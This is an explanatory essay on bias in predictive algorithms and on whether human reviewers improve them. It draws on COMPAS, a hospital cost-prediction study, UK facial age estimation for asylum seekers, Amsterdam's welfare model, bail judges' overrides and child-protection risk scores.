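Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, and 200 people in each district commit a crime this year. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest half its offenders, but they arrest only a quarter of those in the second. The records then show 100 offenders in the first district and 50 in the second. A program that learns from these records will rate residents of the first district as twice as dangerous, though both districts have the same crime rate. Testing won't expose the mistake if it also relies on arrests, because next year's arrests will show the same pattern.

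Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, showed how this might work in Oakland, California. They fed police records of drug crime into a published algorithm that predicts where crime will happen. Its forecasts would have exposed black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs about equally. Extra patrols would then find more crime, which would seem to confirm the forecast. Partly for this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more than studies of rearrest, since court records of who failed to appear don't depend on where police patrol.

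Even complete records can mislead if the program predicts the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3 per cent.

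Using cost as a stand-in for need understated how much care black patients needed. Sick people use more care, but black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients who were equally ill. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and distrust or worse treatment can keep people away. The program correctly predicted that these patients would cost less, and the hospital took this as a sign that they were healthier. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, the black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

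An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed this, because black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The mistake was choosing cost as the target. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers replaced predicted cost with a combination of predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

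### The COMPAS dispute

Whether a system works worse for one group depends on which errors one counts. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who were not charged again, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were charged again, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, against 28 per cent of black defendants. The tool's mistakes therefore tended to hurt black defendants and help white ones.

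The vendor, then called Northpointe, replied that a score should mean the same thing whatever a defendant's race, and that its scores did. Both sides' figures were correct, and ProPublica's own data showed similar reoffending rates among defendants with medium or high scores, at 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the formula that explains how both could be right. It needs four quantities for each group:

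- *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, often called the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool clears.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The tool catches all but the FNR share of them, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the correct flags by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend turns that number into a rate, and *N* cancels:

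FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40 per cent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 200 | 80 |
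| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a false flag as one in group B, because the first term of the formula, *p*/(1 − *p*), is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The other terms are the same for both groups. The Broward County figures fit the same formula. About 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones reoffended, and COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black reoffenders, which widened the gap in false flags.

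A designer could insist on equal error rates instead. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless people and misses 40 per cent of reoffenders in both groups. It then flags 400 people in group A, of whom 300 reoffend, and 280 people in group B, of whom 120 reoffend. A flag is now right 75 per cent of the time in group A and 43 per cent of the time in group B, so a judge who jails everyone flagged jails people in group B on much weaker evidence. No design can satisfy both standards unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

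The arithmetic does not show which standard should take priority. A harmless defendant has good reason to care about the false positive rate, but that rate also depends on whom police arrest. If police stopped arresting 250 of the harmless people in group A whom the tool clears, the group's rate would double to 80 per cent, although the tool would treat every remaining defendant as before. The vendor's standard avoids this problem but assumes that the base rates are accurate. If they differ because police watch one group more closely, as in the two districts above, a tool can meet the vendor's standard and still repeat the prejudice in how police patrol.

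Most published research has used the same kind of test as the vendor. A review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found the tools about equally valid across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found them less valid for defendants of colour. The tools might look worse if researchers compared error rates.

### Guessing ages from faces

A current example of software that works worse on some groups is the facial age estimation that the UK Home Office plans to use on photographs of asylum seekers from 2027. Many people arrive without documents, and the law gives children protections that adults do not have. Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard* that a child whom officials class as an adult can be housed among adults, detained, and interviewed about their asylum claim without a responsible adult in the room. Officers usually make the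 first decision about age before the young person has seen a lawyer.

At present, officers treat someone who claims to be a child as a child unless two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". The Home Office's guide to the plan, *Facial age estimation* (2026), presents the software as a second opinion for those officers, who would still make the decision.

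The ministry tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs, but did not publish the results. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the internal report, dated April 2025. Even the best algorithm tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, and on average it put 17-year-olds above 18. Its average error for male sub-Saharan Africans was double that for other groups. For sub-Saharan girls under 18 the error was 4.6 years, enough for a 14-year-old to be classed as an adult. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group of asylum seekers whose ages were questioned in 2025.

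Conditions at the border are likely to be harder for the algorithms than those in the test. For about 500 people, the data included a photograph from their first meeting with officials, and the quality of these pictures was "routinely worse" than that of later ones. The testers couldn't tell whether the photographs or people's condition after the journey caused the poor estimates.

Lighthouse Reports also analysed American government tests of software from Cognitec, the German company that will supply the Home Office. It is unclear whether Cognitec made the best algorithm in the leaked report. On border photographs, the software judged more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over. On better photographs, from immigration interviews, it did so for more than a third. Across all the photographs, it judged more than half of the West African 16-year-olds to be adults, but less than a quarter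 of the Eastern European ones. Europeans made up under 2 per cent of the asylum seekers whose ages were assessed in 2025.

The usual remedy is a "challenge age", a cut-off above 18 that leaves room for error. Shops often set it at 25. A cut-off of 24 would class far fewer children as adults, but Lighthouse Reports found that it would widen the relative gap between groups. West African 16-year-olds would be more than ten times as likely as Eastern European ones to be classed as adults, compared with just over twice as likely at a cut-off of 18.

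That comparison makes the remedy sound worse than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the higher cut-off reduces wrong classifications from 52 to 10 in every 100 West African children, and from 23 to 1 in every 100 Eastern European children. The ratio between the two groups' error rates rises from about two to ten, but 42 in every 100 West African children are better off. The remedy's real drawback is that it will place more adults among children, which the government is right to treat as a danger too.

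In June 2026 Human Rights Watch, in *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees*, called on the government to scrap the plan, arguing that the software might begin as advice and gradually become authoritative. Human Rights Watch and 62 other organisations also wrote in an open letter, *UK* (2026), that malnutrition, lack of sleep and salt water can make a child's face look older, so software trained on other children's faces may misjudge asylum-seeking children. Training it on asylum-seeking children might help, but the signatories could see no lawful way to get those children's consent.

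The government argues that somebody has to decide and that the alternatives are poor. The Home Office concedes that even the top systems have an error of around 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18, and that performance can vary with ethnicity, skin tone and sex. But it says the software is quick, repeatable and less intrusive than the X-rays and scans it once considered. The technology is also improving. The best average error on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years since American testing began in 2014. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review its tests.

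The government's best argument is officers' own record. According to the Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026), 1,885 people were classed as adults at their first assessment between July and December 2025. By the following April, later assessments had found 326 of them, or 17 per cent, to be children. But 936 had no second assessment on record and 377 were still waiting for a result. Of the 572 who had a second result, 57 per cent were found to be children. People with a good case are more likely to ask for another assessment, so the true error rate probably lies between 17 and 57 per cent. Jha cites an inspector's sample from 2023–24 in which local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children.

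WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* adds that, according to the inspector, officers had no specific training in assessing age until 2023. POST, the UK parliament's science and technology office, notes that the inspector also found their decisions inconsistent. Software might make these decisions more consistent, though it could give the same child a different age if the photo were taken with a better camera.

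None of this shows that the software would do better. The published figures do not compare officers and algorithms on the same people, and the 17 per cent covers all nationalities together, so we can't tell from it whether officers also make more mistakes about Africans. The software's second opinion is also not fully independent, because it looks at the same face as the officer. If a hard journey has made a 16-year-old look 20, both may get the age wrong, and their agreement will make the officer more confident in the mistake.

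### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The Home Office has not said how it will reduce the disparities its testers found. Amsterdam tried to remove disparities in its own system before using it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city wanted to use to pick out welfare applications that needed closer checks for mistakes or fraud. The national scandal over childcare benefits had made people wary of such systems, so the developers took unusual care. They left out nationality, gender and age, avoided obvious stand-ins such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect.

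The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. It had learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations, and leaving out nationality had not removed its traces from the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that developers can correct the data beforehand, add a fairness constraint during training, or adjust the results afterwards. Amsterdam adjusted the data by giving some past cases more weight than others, and the gap shrank.

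In 2023 the city tested Smart Check on real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it that year.

The most likely reason is that the developers had balanced the errors in a set of old investigations, and the new applicants were a different mix of people. The old cases were also an unusual sample because they included only people someone had already decided to investigate. Fixing a bias in past data does not guarantee that it will stay fixed for the next group of applicants, and balancing a model between two groups can shift errors onto a third.

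Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had a more basic objection to treating people who ask for help as possible cheats. Equal error rates would not have resolved that objection.

### Is a biased algorithm easier to correct than a biased person?

People discriminate too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies, some using the random assignment of cases, which suggest that judges and jurors favour members of their own group. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that this kind of prejudice is much harder to prove in a person than in an algorithm. An employer who turns down a black applicant can offer a respectable reason, and may even believe it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the stated target, then rerun the program with only one fact about an applicant changed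 to see whether the score changes. Kleinberg and his colleagues add that this works only if the law makes developers keep these records and open them to inspection.

An earlier experiment shows how much work it takes to detect discrimination by people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more calls back than equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names. This was strong evidence of discrimination among employers in general, but it couldn't show why a particular employer had ignored a particular CV, and it offered no way to change that employer's mind. By contrast, in the hospital study, which Mullainathan also worked on, giving the algorithm a new target removed most of the disparity.

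The hospital case is good evidence for the argument, with the reservation that outside researchers found the bias. Products of this type were in use across the country, and their makers and buyers could have run the same check. The researchers were able to run it because they obtained the scores together with the patients' medical records, which few outsiders ever get.

COMPAS shows that a disparity can be measured without being corrected. ProPublica found the disparity and the vendor explained it, but they still disagreed about what a fair score would be. The formula applies to any yes-or-no decision, so a judge deciding whether to jail people from two groups with different base rates faces the same conflict, usually without knowing it. With an algorithm, the court can at least see the error rates and debate which ones to accept.

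In Amsterdam, the developers measured the bias, corrected it and measured it again, as Kleinberg and his co-authors would want. The correction failed, but because the developers measured again, they found this out during a trial instead of after years of use. The city still had good reason to drop the model, since the trial had not shown that it could do the job better. But the city went back to caseworkers, and a fair comparison would have tested their decisions for bias just as closely.

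The Home Office has the measurements but has withheld them from the people who could challenge them. *Asylum by Algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, says the ministry refused journalists' freedom of information request for the test report because officials needed a "safe space" for debate. In October 2026 the campaign group Foxglove was still asking the home secretary to release the impact assessments, in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026). Chiusi (2026) reports in *Automated Discrimination* that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests about AI in the immigration system.

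An algorithm's bias may be easier to measure than a person's, but measuring it helps a 16-year-old at Dover only if someone outside the ministry can see the results. The ministry could run the software on first-encounter photographs of people whose ages social workers later assessed, and publish its errors and the officers' errors by nationality. Social workers also make mistakes, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would test the government's claim against the decisions the software is supposed to improve.

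## Does a human reviewer make an algorithm's decisions better?

The Home Office says that its officers, not the software, will decide each asylum seeker's age. Other governments give the same assurance about risk scores and fraud checks. In this arrangement, called a human in the loop, a person must approve the algorithm's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Overrides improve accuracy only if they remove more errors than they add.

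Suppose an algorithm decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 mistakes, but also changes 12 of the 90 correct decisions into wrong ones. The number of errors rises from 10 to 18.

This reviewer has some skill. She changes 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and only 13 per cent of the right ones, so she is three times as likely to step in when the algorithm has made a mistake. She does harm anyway, because there are nine times as many right decisions for her to spoil. In general, if *e* is the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils, then:

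error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

This is lower than *e* only if *c*/*s* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If an algorithm errs in 30 per cent of cases, the reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. The reviewer in the example meets that condition and would help. At an error rate of 10 per cent the ratio must exceed 9, and at 2 per cent it must exceed 49. A reviewer who reduces errors can therefore start adding to them when the algorithm improves, even if the reviewer works as before.

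The formula counts all errors equally. If the four corrections each find an abused child and the twelve new errors are unnecessary home visits, most people would want to keep the reviewer.

### People and machines in the laboratory

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons in all. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

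People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better one's results. A hospital that checks only whether its doctors improve with AI may never learn that the AI would have done better without them.

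When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One experiment in the review shows both effects with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

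The AI made 27 errors per 100 in both tasks. People corrected some of its wrong answers and changed some of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised the total to 31 with the hotel reviews and lowered it to 10 with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That would be a problem for oversight policies, because a government usually buys an algorithm expecting it to outperform its staff.

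The kind of task mattered too. Combinations did 0.27 worse than the better party alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a bail judge or a benefits officer does. They did 0.19 better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

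In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made every final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance and gave each party the parts it did best. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive. All the experiments also predate the current generation of AI, which beats people at many more tasks. On this evidence, a reviewer should find it harder to improve the decisions of these newer systems.

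Most participants had little chance to learn the task. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any participants who got this feedback.

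When people got feedback, the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12, but without feedback they did worse by 0.17. When the AI also explained its answers, the gain with feedback grew to 0.30 and the loss without it to 0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never see the outcome cannot learn which explanations to distrust.

These results are tentative. Neither gain is clearly different from zero, and the larger one is based on only 24 comparisons. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They add that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable, as it normally is in a bail court.

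### Pooling independent judgements

Instead of showing a reviewer the machine's answer, an organisation can collect the human and machine judgements separately and combine them by a rule, such as a vote. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of this method that used more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. The diagnoses came from medical professionals and five AI models, and the researchers used them to simulate groups of people, groups of models and mixed groups. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 per cent of the human diagnosticians. Mixed groups did better still, and adding even one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the results.

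Independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose three diagnosticians are each right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as one diagnostician alone.

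In the study, people often gave the right diagnosis when the AI models failed, and vice versa. The advantage of combining their answers was greatest for open questions with many possible answers. This makes sense because two diagnosticians who are wrong about a rare disease will probably name different diseases, so agreement suggests that they are right.

A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer loses some of this benefit, since the answer may influence what the reviewer notices. A simple remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the answer. A clinic could do this for difficult cases, although it takes longer than glancing at a recommendation. The study tested only written cases, not patients, and nobody in it had to decide on a treatment.

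Pooling is harder to imagine in a courtroom, where judges are legally expected to make the decision themselves. Courts have therefore given judges scores as advice, and researchers have studied how judges use them.

### What judges do with risk scores

Most of that research is weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The best evidence comes from the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which is also the source of the comparison between the Public Safety Assessment and an unaided judge.

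In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered the cases in the order they came in. The judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only for even-numbered cases. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or criminal history.

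The printout changed the judge's decisions very little. The judge released people on a signature in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 cases with it. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

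The judge's decisions were better than following the score alone would have been, because the judge ignored much of its harsh advice. But the judge would have done as well without the score, so the county gained nothing from combining the two.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also worked out when showing the score would have helped most. Their best rule would show the score only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, and a warning flag for violence. This rule would lower the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

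Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favourable view of judges. They studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city that was one of the first places to adopt a pretrial score. NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges there overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

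To measure whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared misconduct among those 80 with misconduct among the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest. This kept judges from looking worse just because they were more lenient than the algorithm. Some of the algorithm's 80 were in jail, so the researchers used similar defendants released by other judges to estimate how many would have committed misconduct, much as in the New York studies.

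On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random.

The two groups of judges had similar experience and politics, though the less accurate ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of demanding money. The less accurate judges put more weight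 on demographic facts such as race. In their decisions, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the following work periods. The accurate judges showed no such reaction.

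This is useful evidence about how people override well, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covers only 62 judges, so the accurate 10 per cent are about six people. A court that wanted to give such judges more freedom and restrict the others would have to record each judge's overrides and what followed, because seniority would not identify the accurate ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, the judge could correct the score's harsh threshold just by being more lenient. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed the threshold from the comparison and tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better. Judges may be good at noticing that a tool is too harsh in general but poor at identifying the particular people it has misjudged.

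### When an override is not a mistake

A judge may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. Virginia introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score, but that it did not detectably reduce imprisonment or crime.

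According to an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), offenders who scored just low enough to receive a recommendation against prison got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those who just missed it. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations and used the score less over time.

Youth explains much of the gap. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people received high risk scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they think the young are less to blame. The chance of imprisonment for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, when it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the score in full.

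This is the omitted payoff problem again, because Virginia's judges may have known the risk well but had other aims. That possibility gives some reason to doubt the larger claims about judges' mistakes elsewhere. Angelova and colleagues tried to address the problem by choosing a setting where judges must by law consider only misconduct, and by checking that their results held across ages and races.

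Judges in Virginia also departed from the scores in ways that are harder to defend. They were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. In the courts where the scores influenced sentencing most, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew.

Advice can also change what a judge risks by being wrong. A judge who releases someone who then commits a murder can at least tell the newspapers that the algorithm recommended it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adds that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing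 new about the defendant, so the recommendations probably changed their decisions by protecting them from blame.

The public scrutiny of an election can push judges in the opposite direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed while they were following the advice more often, so their decisions were not noticeably better.

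### Two successes in child protection

The most encouraging evidence comes from American child protection agencies, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score from 1 to 20 that estimates a child's chance of ending up in care or being the subject of another report. For the highest-risk cases, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

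A technical fault then made some scores wrong by recording certain facts about families as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to see whether staff would follow wrong scores. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one staff saw.

Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Children who should have been in the highest-risk group were about as likely to get an investigation whatever score the screen showed. Staff seem to have had good reason to worry, since more than half of the cases scored too low in that range led the agency to offer services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

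Staff were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. When the system wrongly put a family in the group that needed a supervisor's approval, staff still investigated 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for everyone in that group, whether the score was right or wrong. Most of the errors were small, so few cases showed how staff would treat a wildly wrong score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the county's records themselves. When the software lost a family's history, staff could find it. They had also learned to screen calls before there was a score. It is an open question whether new staff who had always worked with the score would do as well, and it matters because every agency will eventually be made up of such people.

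Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, went further and measured what happened to the children. In their randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, teams of about five workers could consult a similar score for only some families. The score predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. Using it was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

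Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The agency investigated more children who were at risk of harm and fewer who were in better health, without investigating more families overall. Workers with the score also investigated low-risk black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-risk children, and there was no clear sign that this led to more harm. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, so that result is less certain.

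Oddly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, but notes from their meetings suggest how the score still helped. Workers usually have a few minutes to search a family's records and decide. With a score that summed up the history, they seem to have spent less of that time searching and more discussing what had changed in the family and what the caller had reported. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

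Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting an algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. This estimate is therefore less certain than their finding that injuries fell.

The design of this tool probably explains part of its success. It gave workers a prediction about foster care, so they still had to judge for themselves whether a visit tomorrow would do any good. The Dane County printout, by contrast, included a recommendation on the decision the judge had to make, which left the judge little to do except agree or disagree.

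### Automation bias and selective adherence

Critics of human review usually worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first studied it among pilots and later in medicine. A pilot may overlook a fault because no alarm went off, or shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and stop relying on a generally good system after seeing it make a mistake.

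Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. They asked 605 people to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written assessment from the personnel department and a score out of 10 for future performance, supposedly 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe. Half thought the score came from an algorithm, and the rest thought it was from human experts.

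Only 11.5 per cent of people dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9 per cent did when it came from experts. Most instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment.

This is good evidence that people do not always defer to machines, but the test was easy because the conflicting evidence appeared beside the score in a short table. An official with 60 files to review may have to search for the document that contradicts the computer, and automation bias is largely a failure to make that kind of search.

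Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also studied selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. In a second experiment, with 904 people, they sometimes gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. Participants were more likely to follow the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan surname. Whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

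The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, showed no such pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

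Selective adherence is a serious problem for human review because it can lead to unfair decisions even when the algorithm is fair. Suppose a tool gives 100 black and 100 white defendants the same low score, and a judge overrides it for 30 of the black defendants and 10 of the white ones. An auditor who examined only the tool would miss this disparity. Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override low scores for black defendants than for white ones.

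Showing people how an algorithm works is a popular remedy for misplaced trust, but it can backfire. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only its answer. When the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, participants who could see the formula were worse at correcting the mistake. The extra detail may have distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

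### What oversight policies assume

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions made only by a machine, some require that officials be free to override it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that nearly all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He adds that the policies may do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. He would require institutions to justify an algorithm before adopting it, instead of relying on individual officials to catch its mistakes.

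Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach a more reassuring conclusion about the courts, where they find no sign that judges rely on scores as a mental shortcut. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia they did so more over time. This counts against the fear that judges will simply approve what an algorithm recommends. But the evidence comes mostly from a few American tools and from judges, who have more independence than almost any other official, so a junior caseworker with a daily target may behave quite differently.

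But frequent overrides do not resolve Green's objection. In the city that Angelova and her colleagues studied, most judges who ignored the score half the time still made the decisions worse. To be useful, a reviewer has to disagree with the algorithm in the right cases.

A reviewer may also serve purposes other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a study by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price of how the law uses human reviewers, explains that besides correcting errors, a reviewer may be there to take over in an emergency, slow the process down, treat the person affected with respect, or be someone who can be held to account. These jobs need different skills and can conflict. A clerk who listens to applicants needs time for each of them, while one who catches rare software faults needs technical training. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's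 job, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding at it.

### What a reviewer needs

The evidence suggests fairly clearly that, to correct an algorithm's errors, a reviewer needs information that the algorithm lacks or may have got wrong. Allegheny County's staff had the caller's account and the original records, and the most accurate bail judges used facts about health and money that were not in the score. An officer who looks at the same photograph as the age-estimation software has much less to add.

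Reviewers also need time to use that information. In the child protection trial, the score seems to have helped partly by saving time on routine searches. If an agency uses the saved time to give each worker more cases, it removes part of what made the tool useful.

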